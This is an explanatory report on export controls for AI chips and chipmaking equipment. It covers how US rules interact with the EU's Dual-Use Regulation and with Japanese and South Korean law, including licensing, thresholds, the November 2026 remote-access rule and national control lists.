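# How the EU, Japan and South Korea coordinate export controls on AI chips

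## What are AI chip export controls, and why do the EU, Japan and South Korea matter to them?

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. States have long applied such controls to arms and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also applied them to AI chips and chipmaking machines, chiefly against China. An AI chip is a processor, such as an Nvidia data-centre GPU, built for training or running large AI models.

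No country makes AI chips alone. Firms in the EU, Japan and South Korea supply machines, materials and memory that chipmakers need, and each jurisdiction has its own export law. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes an American official who acknowledged after the first US rules that they would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". The concern is backfilling, in which firms in one country make sales that another country has forbidden its own firms to make.

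### Licences and the four kinds of control

An exporter who needs a licence applies to a national authority, stating what the goods are, who will receive them and what the recipient will do with them. The authority grants the licence, sometimes with conditions, or refuses it. In the United States this authority is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. How strict a control is depends partly on the policy officials follow when they review applications. An applicant should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. BIS can therefore loosen a control considerably by changing the review policy, without removing the licence requirement.

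American law also applies to transactions abroad. A company can need a BIS licence to ship a controlled item from one foreign country to another (a "reexport") or to change its user or use within a single foreign country (an "in-country transfer").

CSIS sorts the American controls on chips into four kinds, according to what triggers the licence requirement.

A list-based control applies to an item because of its technical properties. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, and in October 2022 it added four entries for high-performance chips and for related equipment and software. The entry for the most powerful AI chips, 3A090.a, depends partly on total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The entry covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

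An end-user control restricts sales to a named buyer. BIS publishes an Entity List of firms, people and institutions that suppliers may not serve without a licence, and Huawei has been on it for years. In November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. American companies, including Nvidia, now need a licence to sell it technology (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*).

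End-use controls, often called catch-alls, restrict items because of how they will be used, even if the items themselves are ordinary. In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for otherwise uncontrolled items bound for the production of advanced chips in China, which it then defined as logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, and storage memory (NAND) with 128 layers or more. A vacuum pump that appears on no list needs a licence if the seller knows it is going to such a factory.

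The last kind, the services control, restricts what people do even when they ship nothing. Under the US Persons Rule, an American engineer needs a licence to maintain a machine at an advanced Chinese chip factory, even if the machine contains nothing American. BIS had previously used this power mainly against weapons of mass destruction. It extended the power to chips by reasoning that support for advanced chip production "could involve" support for such weapons, a step CSIS calls novel.

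### How American rules reach goods made abroad

Most AI chips do not enter the United States before their first sale, so a control on exports from the United States would not cover them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore uses the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US controls to foreign-made items that are the direct product of US technology or software, or that come from a plant whose equipment is itself the direct product of such technology. Almost every advanced chip factory in the world uses some machines from US companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, so the second criterion covers almost every advanced chip.

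The rule requires a licence for only some of these goods. BIS looks at how an item was made, and also at what it is or who will receive it. In October 2023, for example, BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List with a marking that triggers the rule. Any foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs) then needed a BIS licence to deliver chips to them, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a trade-law bulletin from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A Taiwanese or South Korean foundry would need one even if the sale were legal at home.

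*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024) widened the rule again. Certain foreign chipmaking equipment now falls under US control if it contains any US-origin integrated circuits. BIS counts a circuit as US-origin if American machines helped to make it, and CSIS concludes that this covers effectively all chips. On that reading, the controller chips inside a Dutch or Japanese machine bring it under US jurisdiction, though BIS exempted equipment exported from some allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.

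Even when BIS has jurisdiction over a shipment, it cannot stop it in Rotterdam or Busan. It depends on Dutch or Korean officers to do that, and they enforce their own law. BIS can fine the seller or cut it off from American technology, which is a serious threat to a large company but a much smaller one to a shell company set up for a single deal.

### One chip's supply chain

Nvidia designs the H200, an AI chip that appears in the 2026 rules, in California, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes it. Most leading AI chips are likewise designed in the United States and made by TSMC.

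TSMC starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon. The two largest wafer makers, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, are Japanese. Machines coat the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive film. Japanese firms dominate the supply of advanced photoresists, and Tokyo Electron builds most of the machines that apply and develop them. A lithography machine then prints the circuit pattern onto the film with light. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells EUV machines. ASML depends on two German suppliers. Zeiss makes the mirrors that guide the light, and Trumpf makes the laser used to generate it. The wafer then goes through repeated etching, deposition and inspection, mostly on American and Japanese equipment.

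The finished processor needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. This high-bandwidth memory consists of chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. An H200 has six stacks. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's supply, and the American firm Micron makes most of the rest. TSMC joins the processor and memory in one package on a base layer, and Japanese companies are again leading suppliers of that layer. Other firms build the packages into servers and ship them to data centres. CSIS cites an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders about 70 times before the product reaches its buyer.

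The three therefore have strong control over the making of AI chips but less over the finished chips. If the Netherlands refuses a licence to export a lithography machine to China, the refusal limits what Chinese factories can make years later but doesn't reduce the number of AI chips arriving in China that month. Restricting high-bandwidth memory has a faster effect, because a Chinese firm that has designed its own AI chip needs memory stacks to finish it.

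Finished chips also pass through the EU, Japan and South Korea, or stay there. Data centres in all three hold large numbers of Nvidia processors and rent out their computing power, and companies resell servers and transfer them between flights at hubs such as Frankfurt and Incheon. When a trader sends an H200 server from Germany to a third country, the shipment is both an export under German law and a reexport under American law. Diversion happens at this stage, when controlled items go to a forbidden place, user or use after an apparently lawful sale.

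### The American rules from 2022 to mid-2026

The United States introduced the first rules on 7 October 2022. They required a licence to sell high-end AI chips to anyone operating in China, and restricted the equipment and services that Chinese factories would need to make their own. The United States acted alone, and the items were not on any list agreed by the multilateral export-control forums. Nvidia responded by making slightly slower chips for Chinese customers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judged that these chips gave "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

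On 17 October 2023 BIS extended the controls to many more chips and chipmaking machines. It said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy or manufacture advanced chips. The new rules also based the licence requirement on where a company is headquartered, so that a Chinese firm could not avoid it by taking delivery through a subsidiary in another country.

On 2 December 2024, the United States widened the Foreign Direct Product Rule and added 140 entities to the Entity List. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists eight new and eight revised control-list entries, covering high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment, and related software and technology. These changes affected South Korea more directly than any earlier controls, because high-bandwidth memory is largely Korean and Korean factories use American machines.

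The AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, whereas earlier rules were aimed at China and a limited set of other destinations. It also covered model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and set security standards for sites that store advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains. The rule put Japan, South Korea and ten EU members, including Germany and the Netherlands, in a favoured group with few limits. The other seventeen EU members, including Poland, would have faced caps on how many chips they could import, although the EU is a single market in which goods move freely. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would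 not enforce the rule.

BIS then relaxed its policy. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January 2026, moved applications to sell the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the strict conditions, which are certification that American buyers have enough supply, third-party testing in the United States, and safeguards on who the customer is and who can use the chips remotely. The US government made this change after spending three years asking allies to withhold equipment from China.

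Ending enforcement of the Diffusion Rule had also made it unclear whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China still needed a licence. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that they did, and that the requirement had applied continuously since November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company's branch in Munich or Osaka therefore needs a licence just as its head office does. BIS added that "bona fide" data-centre operators could, until further notice, keep using chips they already had, but Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the guidance did not define "bona fide".

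### The rule of November 2026

All these rules governed where chips went and who received them. A Chinese AI developer could avoid them by renting computing power over the internet from chips in, for example, Malaysia. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS itself had placed cloud computing outside export controls in a 2009 opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014.

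BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), filed on 16 November and in force since 19 November, narrows that exemption. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, "wherever located", if it knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one site or across linked sites. 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に 中国系企業に計算力を貸す海外拠点は許可制* (2026), a Japanese news report, puts this at 2,500 chips at the 4,800 mark. An H200 scores close to 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the limit, which is a small cluster by the standards of current AI training.

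The owner or operator of a data centre must also obtain a licence if the centre bought its chips lawfully but later takes on a large Chinese tenant. Centres that already had such tenants have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS excluded commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products and posts for online shops and social media.

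The legality of the earlier rentals is now disputed. In the new rule, BIS says its existing controls already applied where a Chinese company was the main remote user, meaning that it used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable", and the 2009 and 2014 opinions do give operators an argument that the rentals were lawful. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reported that restricted Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars had meanwhile gone to data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

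The rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide and treated some EU countries differently from others. It restores licence requirements for the country groups BIS has long treated as a concern, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Shipments to American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports them.

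The five do not include Japan, South Korea or any EU member state. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea are also outside the older groups of concern, so shipping AI chips to a German or Japanese company in its own country does not require an American licence based on destination. But the data-centre control does apply there, so an operator in Frankfurt, Osaka or Seoul that rents 800 H200s to a Chinese developer needs a licence, as one in Johor does, and must look into who owns its customers. The Foreign Direct Product Rule for AI chips also still applies worldwide, as Morrison Foerster notes, so a chip made in Taiwan and sold in Europe stays under American jurisdiction after the sale.

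The controls also affect South Korea as a manufacturer. BIS presumes that any advanced logic chip leaving a foundry or packaging plant is a controlled AI chip unless the firm can show otherwise. One way to show this was to have an approved packaging company confirm that the chip had fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion. Six of the 24 approved companies, including Samsung, are South Korean, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). BIS has now closed this route, and a similar one based on the foundry's own checks, to chips whose designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is in a country of concern or one of the five. Unless such a designer gets American approval itself, the Korean plant needs a licence to ship the chips. The change is meant to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia from ordering AI chips in pieces small enough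 to pass the transistor test.

BIS has also given other governments a reason to enforce the rule. It will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may consider penalties including import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips and a lower standing in the American export-control system. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

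## What can the EU and its member states restrict?

*Regulation (EU) 2021/821* contains most of the EU's export-control law for chips and chipmaking equipment. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted it in May 2021, and it applies directly in all 27 member states. It governs exports of dual-use items from the EU and, to a lesser extent, their transit, technical assistance such as repairs, and brokering (arranging sales between countries outside the EU).

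### Who decides

The Regulation's list of controlled items, Annex I, is the same in every member state. The European Commission, the EU's executive, updates it. Anyone sending a listed item out of the EU needs a licence, whatever the destination.

National authorities do almost everything else, including deciding on licence applications, investigating suspected breaches and imposing penalties. The Regulation requires only that these penalties be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". When deciding on a licence, authorities consider international commitments, sanctions, their own foreign and security policy, and the risk of diversion. Authorities in different member states can reach different decisions on similar sales.

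A company applies for an export licence in the member state where it is established, and the licence is valid throughout the EU. A German trader applies to the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) even if the servers will leave through Rotterdam. If the goods are in another member state when the trader applies, BAFA must in most cases consult that state, and an objection made within ten working days is binding on BAFA. Any other member state can argue that the export might harm its essential security interests and ask for talks, but BAFA may still grant the licence. National authorities also notify one another when they refuse a licence.

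### The 2025 update of the common list

Until 2025 the Commission copied into Annex I what states had already agreed in the international control forums. The most important forum for chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which works by consensus and includes Russia. Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry body, describes it as deadlocked because Russia repeatedly vetoes new technologies. The Commission's explanatory memorandum to its 2025 update attributes the small number of changes agreed in 2024 to difficulties caused by "the behaviour of Russia".

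Article 17 of the Regulation lets the Commission amend Annex I only in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of the forums or under international treaties. On 23 May 2025, the member states told the Commission that all of them had accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The Commission treated these as commitments within the meaning of Article 17, although the items were not on Wassenaar's own list. An exporter could contest that interpretation in court. Unlike a unanimous Wassenaar decision, this method does not need Russia's agreement, but it relied on the agreement of every EU government.

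The Commission adopted the update on 8 September 2025. Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, as the European Studies Unit at the University of Liège explains in *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. Neither objected, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) took effect on 15 November.

The new entries that go beyond the Wassenaar list are numbered in the 500s. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists every change, including some for metal powders and 3D printers. The semiconductor and computing entries are as follows.

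| Entry | Items | Main threshold or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 3A501.a.15 | Chips for use in extreme cold | Designed to work at 4.5 kelvin or below |
| 3A501.a.16 | Processors, including AI chips | Total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more |
| 3A501.b.13 | Parametric amplifiers, which boost very faint signals | Designed to work below 1 kelvin, at 2 to 15 gigahertz, with very low noise |
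| 3A502.i | Boards and modules with reprogrammable chips | 1.8 million or more lookup-table inputs |
| 3A504 | Cryogenic cooling systems | Set cooling power at about 0.1 or 4 kelvin |
| 3B501.a.4 | Machines that grow silicon or silicon-germanium layers | A pre-cleaning chamber, and growth below 685°C |
| 3B501.f | Lithography machines | Light below 193 nanometres, or features of 45 nanometres or less with an overlay error of at most 1.50 nanometres |
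| 3B501.k | Dry-etching machines | Removal of silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon, or three specified features for directional etching |
| 3B501.l and m | EUV masks, which carry the circuit pattern, and pellicles, the films that protect them | Masks not already listed; pellicles specially designed for EUV |
| 3B501.n | Deposition machines | Eight groups, including certain tungsten, cobalt and ruthenium processes |
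| 3B503 and 3D507 | Electron microscopes for imaging chips, and software that reconstructs a chip's layout from the images | Seven specifications for the microscope |
| 3B504 | Equipment for testing wafers in extreme cold | 4.5 kelvin or below, wafers of 100 millimetres or more |
| 3C507 to 3C509 | Isotopically purified silicon and germanium materials | Less than 0.08% of specified other isotopes |
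| 3E505 | Know-how for gate-all-around transistors, the type in the newest chips | Includes the settings for individual production steps |
| 4A506 | Quantum computers and their specialised components | 34 or more quantum bits, with error limits that depend on the number |
| 4A507 | Computers, boards and components | Contain a processor listed in 3A501.a.16 |

The update also extended existing entries for software and technology to much of this equipment.

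### Which AI chips and machines it covers

Current AI accelerators comfortably meet the threshold in the new processor entry. An Nvidia H200 has more than twice the required TPP, and a server built around it falls under 4A507. The processor entry does not distinguish between data-centre and consumer processors. An older computer entry, 4A003, is a poor test for AI hardware because it is based on performance in 64-bit arithmetic, which is needed for scientific simulations but mostly not for AI training.

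The EU threshold is a TPP of 6,000, higher than the American one of 4,800, and at least one well-known chip falls between them. Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 4,992 and puts it outside the EU entry. But a worked example in the regulation gives 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits as enough to reach 6,000. This is an arithmetic error, since 300 times 16 is 4,800 and a chip would need 375 trillion operations a second to reach the threshold. An exporter who relied on the example would treat the A100 as listed. Chips that Nvidia slowed down for Chinese customers, such as the H20 with a TPP of about 2,400, are below the threshold by either calculation.

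None of the 2025 entries mentions high-bandwidth memory, although the American list does. Memory already fitted to an H200 needs a licence as part of the package, but the update did not cover memory stacks exported on their own.

The new lithography entry uses a different constant in a formula. Annex I already covered EUV machines because of the short wavelength of their light. Whether it covered immersion machines, which use 193-nanometre light and print through a film of water, depended on the smallest feature they could produce. The list estimates this by multiplying the wavelength by a constant and dividing by the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the lens gathers. ASML's immersion machines have an aperture of 1.35. The old constant of 0.35 gives 50 nanometres, just above the 45-nanometre limit, so the machines were not covered. The new entry uses 0.25, which gives 36 nanometres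 and brings them under control. It exempts the less accurate ones through the overlay test, which measures how precisely a machine aligns one layer of the pattern with the layer beneath.

The Commission has since extended the list again. According to *Check your material master*, a notice by the trade-software company AEB, Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, in force since 20 November 2026, added equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for EUV lithography and masks, and for cleaning single wafers. It also expanded the group of integrated circuits in 3A501.

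### Unlisted items and cargo in transit

Article 4 of the Regulation provides a catch-all for goods outside Annex I. It applies to goods for use in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use as parts in military goods unlawfully exported from the EU. An exporter needs a licence once the national authority has warned it of such a use. An exporter that already knows of such a use must report it to the authority and wait for a decision.

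These uses cover much less than the American catch-all for chip factories. Regulation 2021/821 defines military use as building an item into military goods, using equipment to develop, produce or maintain such goods, or using unfinished products in a plant that makes them. A vacuum pump for a Chinese factory that makes commercial AI processors fits none of these, no matter how advanced the factory is. A server below the TPP threshold might qualify if a weapons institute used it to develop a missile, but would be very unlikely to qualify if an internet company used it to train a chatbot.

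Even the military clause may not apply to China. The Regulation counts an arms embargo only if it comes from a decision or common position of the Council, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding UN Security Council resolution. The EU's embargo on China goes back to a political declaration that European leaders made in June 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square. That declaration takes none of these forms, so an exporter could argue that the clause does not cover China.

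Member states may extend the catch-all to exporters who only have grounds for suspicion. Sixteen have done so, according to the European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (May 2026), although in Belgium the rule covers only Flanders and Wallonia. The sixteen include Italy, Austria, Sweden and Finland, but not Germany, France, the Netherlands or Spain. A dealer who suspects that an unlisted machine will go to a missile plant therefore has to apply for a licence in Denmark, but not in Germany unless BAFA has given a warning.

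Brokering rules also vary. A trader in Germany who arranges the sale of H200s from Malaysia to China needs a licence only if the trader learns, from the authority or otherwise, that the chips may serve one of the Article 4 uses. Fifteen states, including the Netherlands but not Germany or France, have extended their brokering controls in some form to unlisted goods.

Listing AI chips in 2025 also allowed authorities at airports and seaports to stop foreign chips that are only passing through the EU, again if the chips may be meant for an Article 4 use. If a pallet of H200s changes planes in Frankfurt on its way from Taiwan to a commercial data centre in China, German officials can use this power only if they have some sign of weapons use or military use in a country under an arms embargo. However, if the final destination changes during the stop and the carrier has to file a new exit declaration,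 the Regulation treats the shipment as a re-export, which requires a licence for any listed item. The same rule applies to servers that a German company has imported and later sells abroad.

Renting out computing power seems to fall outside the Regulation. Its definition of an export covers goods that leave the EU, and software or technology transmitted or made available abroad. A Frankfurt data centre that runs a Chinese customer's training job exports neither its chips nor the technology for making them. EU law therefore has no equivalent of the American data-centre rule of November 2026.

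### National lists

A member state can restrict unlisted items under Article 9 for reasons of public security or human rights. It must notify the Commission, which publishes a compilation of the national lists. The first compilation appeared on 20 October 2023 (European Studies Unit [ESU], 2023). It contained Dutch controls on chipmaking machines and Spanish controls on quantum computing, 3D printing and other technologies, according to the trade newsletter WTTL.

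The Netherlands acted first on chipmaking equipment, after a deal with the United States and Japan. From 1 September 2023 it required export licences for immersion lithography machines with an overlay error of at most 1.50 nanometres, for some deposition equipment and for EUV pellicles. On 7 September 2024 it extended the requirement to machines with an error of up to 2.40 nanometres. These include ASML's 1970i and 1980i models, which had until then needed American licences in some cases. The government added certain measuring and inspection equipment from 1 April 2025.

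The Netherlands kept its national control list after the EU adopted similar entries. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Dutch list still covered lithography, deposition, etching and measuring equipment, with related software and technology. Article 9 applies only to items outside Annex I, the EU's common list, so the Dutch list should cover only equipment that Annex I omits. In lithography, the most likely examples are the machines between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres, which the Netherlands controlled in 2024 and the Commission did not add to Annex I in 2025.

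Other states concentrated on newer technologies. Spain adopted its list in 2023, and France, Germany and Italy followed in 2024. The four lists overlapped a good deal, notably on quantum computers and the means of making advanced chips. A legal briefing on Mondaq warned that such national measures could leave exporters in the single market facing different rules in different countries.

The 2025 update replaced some of these national controls with EU ones. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs explained in *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force* that quantum technology and some chipmaking equipment would move from the Finnish list to the EU list, Annex I. Only Spain, the Netherlands and Finland contributed to the July 2026 compilation. The absence of Germany, France and Italy suggests that Annex I by then covered most of what they had controlled nationally.

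Spain's remaining list includes equipment for making and inspecting semiconductors, quantum computers, surveillance systems, and machines for 3D-printing explosives and propellants. Finland's list is more relevant to AI chips because it covers high-performance integrated circuits such as GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI processors), along with related computers and technology. Annex I had covered processors with a TPP of 6,000 or more since the previous November, so the Finnish entry presumably applies to processors below that threshold, perhaps including the A100. The November 2026 expansion of 3A501 may also cover some of these.

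A national list binds exporters in the country that adopted it. Article 10 lets other member states rely on that list, but only case by case. Suppose a dealer in Belgium wants to sell a used immersion machine with an overlay error of 2 nanometres to China. The Dutch list does not by itself prevent the sale, but the responsible Belgian authority can require a licence by telling the dealer that the machine may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights. If the authority does not learn of the sale, it cannot notify the dealer, and the dealer needs no licence under Article 10. In Finland, the foreign ministry's export control unit is responsible for notifying exporters, according to the ministry's *European Commission publishes compilation of national export control lists*.

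Article 10 is therefore useful for controlling chips and machines mainly when the authority notices a sale. It covers more than the Article 4 catch-all, because "public security" is not limited to weapons programmes or embargoed countries. Article 11 also lets the state with the list control goods that are sent out of the EU through another member state. The Netherlands, for example, may require a licence to move a machine to Belgium if the seller or the authority knows that it will then leave the EU, provided that it will not be processed in Belgium first and that a direct export would also have needed an individual licence.

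### Why the EU lists neither companies nor countries

Regulation 2021/821 does not allow the Commission or national authorities to draw up an equivalent of the American Entity List, because its licence requirements are based on an item or its use. An authority can do something similar by warning an exporter about a particular buyer under Article 4 and sharing the buyer's name with other member states. However, the warning binds only the exporter who receives it, and the suspected use must be one that Article 4 covers.

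The EU names companies in its sanctions, including firms in mainland China and Hong Kong that it listed for supplying Russia's arms industry. EU exporters face tight limits on selling these firms dual-use goods. Sanctions are foreign-policy decisions and need the agreement of all 27 governments, while the Dual-Use Regulation is trade law that a majority can adopt. No EU sanctions programme is aimed at Chinese AI or chipmaking. EU law therefore allows a German firm to sell Huawei equipment that is not on a control list, although American law may forbid the sale.

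The licence requirement in Annex I also applies to every destination outside the EU, and Lester notes that national lists do too unless otherwise specified. Authorities distinguish between countries when they grant licences. A standing EU authorisation lets companies send most listed items to close partners, including Japan and the United States, without applying each time. It does not cover South Korea. Exports to China generally need a licence for a named exporter, which officials can refuse because of who the buyer is.

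Dutch ministers present their equipment controls as neutral in this sense too. One reason is that a rule that does not mention China gives Beijing less of a pretext for retaliation. A neutral rule also requires a licence for a lithography machine whether the seller invoices it to Malaysia or to China, so giving a false destination does not avoid the application. However, outsiders learn little about policy from the text of the law. The Dutch government could refuse every application to export a certain machine to China one year and grant half of them the next without changing its list.

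A licence requirement is far from a ban. Member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, up from €71 billion in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). The 2024 total was 3% of all goods exported from the EU. China was the largest destination with 25% of the value, followed by the United States with 21%, the United Kingdom and South Korea with 7% each, and Ukraine with 3%. Authorities refused 487 transactions because of end-use risks.

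That number leaves out companies that never applied because they expected a refusal. It also can't be compared with the €77.6 billion to calculate a refusal rate, because it counts transactions rather than their value. The figures are from 2024, before the processor entry came into force, so they are a guide to the licensing system as a whole, not to how it treats AI chips.

### The review that began in 2026

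In June 2026 the Commission began evaluating the whole Regulation, as Article 26 requires. Its 12-week public consultation ran from July to 15 October. The Commission said changes might be needed to deal with new security threats while reducing paperwork for businesses, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). Companies, trade associations and universities had until early September to answer separate surveys, and the Commission plans to interview some of the affected companies, according to the consultancy PwC's *EU Commission*.

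These aims are general and don't amount to a draft law. The review could revisit the condition in Article 17 that ties Annex I to the international forums, along with the legal doubt about the 2025 method. It could also make the suspicion rule uniform, or let a national list take effect in other member states without a warning to each exporter. The last two changes would move power away from national governments, which have guarded their control over security decisions. Any of these changes would need a formal proposal from the Commission and approval from both Parliament and the Council.

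In the meantime, the Commission wants to keep its power to adopt delegated acts, the instrument behind the 2025 update. It argued for a further five years in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). It used the power seven times between September 2021 and December 2025. Six of the acts changed the list of items, and one excluded Russia from the standing authorisations. Delegated acts are much quicker than new legislation. In 2025, less than six months passed between the governments' commitments in May and the new controls taking effect.

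## What can Japan and South Korea restrict?

In Japan and South Korea, the national government writes the control list, decides on licences and punishes offenders. The EU divides these tasks between the Commission and 27 member states. Japan has controlled chipmaking machines since 2023, and later added AI chips, without waiting for agreement in the international forums. South Korean law did not allow controls without such agreement until August 2024, but the Korean list now has its own entry for AI chips.

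### Japan's law and its control list

Japan controls exports under its 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Article 48 requires a licence to export certain goods, and Article 25 requires one to provide certain technology to a foreign person or country. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) decides on applications for both. For example, a company needs an Article 48 licence to ship a listed etching machine to Shanghai and an Article 25 licence to email the machine's design files there.

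Sharing technology inside Japan can also count as an export. A university may need a licence to share controlled know-how with a visiting researcher under the strong influence of a foreign government, according to a guide from the software company TIMEWELL, *Japan's 2025 Advanced Semiconductor Export Control Amendment and All-Destination Licensing* (Hamamoto, 2026).

Under the Act, a Cabinet order names broad categories, such as "integrated circuits", and a METI ordinance sets the technical specifications within each category. METI can therefore add a new kind of chip to an existing category by amending its ordinance, but adding a new category requires a Cabinet decision. Neither step needs a vote in parliament.

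Japan can also act without an international agreement. The CSIS study *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) points out that Article 48 lets the government control an export that "is deemed to obstruct the maintenance of international peace and security". In 2025, by contrast, the European Commission could go beyond the Wassenaar list only after all 27 EU governments had accepted new commitments.

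### What Japan has added since 2023

In March 2023 METI published plans to control 23 types of advanced chipmaking equipment, and the controls took effect on 23 July. The ministry said it wanted to prevent military use. The new items complemented the Wassenaar Arrangement and took account of other countries' latest controls on such equipment, according to METI's *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023). According to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, the licence requirement applies to every destination, so a Japanese company needs a licence to send a listed machine to Dresden as well as to Wuhan.

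In September 2024 Japan added scanning electron microscopes and technology for gate-all-around transistors to its export control list. The EU added similar items to its common list 14 months later.

A larger package followed in January 2025. Allen and Goldston date its announcement to 17 January. Newspapers counted 21 items, but Hamamoto could not find that number in METI's documents. The public consultation ran from 31 January to 1 March, according to *２０２４年度定例のリスト改正等を含むパブリックコメントが開始* (2025) by CISTEC, a nongovernmental body that supports Japan's export-control system. METI's *外国為替令及び輸出貿易管理令等（重要・新興品目等）の改正の概要について* (2025) lists 20 new entries for electronics and computers in the final version, as well as others for items such as metal 3D printers. The final version took effect on 28 May 2025.

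This package put AI chips on the Japanese list. According to METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025), a listed chip had to have a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more, the threshold the EU adopted later that year. It also had to exchange data with chips other than working memory at a combined rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second. A related entry covered computers containing such chips.

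The condition on data rates left a gap that the US had already had to close in its own rules. The US rules of October 2022 contained a similar condition, and Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 chip for Chinese customers. The H800 kept the H100's speed in AI calculations, but its main link to other chips ran at only 400 gigabytes a second. BIS dropped the condition in October 2023. Japan adopted it in 2025 and dropped it from 14 February 2026, according to METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025). The Japanese entry now covers any chip with at least one digital processor and a TPP of 6,000 or more.

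The 2026 revision also changed how exporters calculate TPP. Under the earlier text, they multiplied a chip's speed by the bit length of its inputs or outputs, whichever was longer. Nvidia's A100 multiplies 16-bit numbers but can produce 32-bit results, so on a literal reading it scored 9,984 and needed a licence. Exporters now use only the bit length of the inputs. The A100 therefore scores 4,992 and is outside the list, as it is in the EU.

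METI's new worked example contains the same arithmetic error as the EU regulation. METI correctly gives 375 trillion operations a second at 16 bits as enough to reach 6,000, but the equivalent it adds in brackets works out at only 300 trillion. That figure would be right for the American threshold of 4,800, so drafters in Brussels and Tokyo probably both adapted a text written for the American rule and did not update every number.

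Most of the other entries from May 2025 concern the machines and software that chipmakers use. Chinese factories cannot buy EUV machines, so they print fine patterns by exposing a layer several times with older immersion machines. METI added software for designing chips made this way and the masks used to make them. It also listed equipment for upgrading immersion machines, if the upgrade brings the machine within set limits for resolution and overlay error (2.4 nanometres or less) and raises its output by at least 1%. Other entries cover EUV masks and inspection machines that detect defects of 21 nanometres or less.

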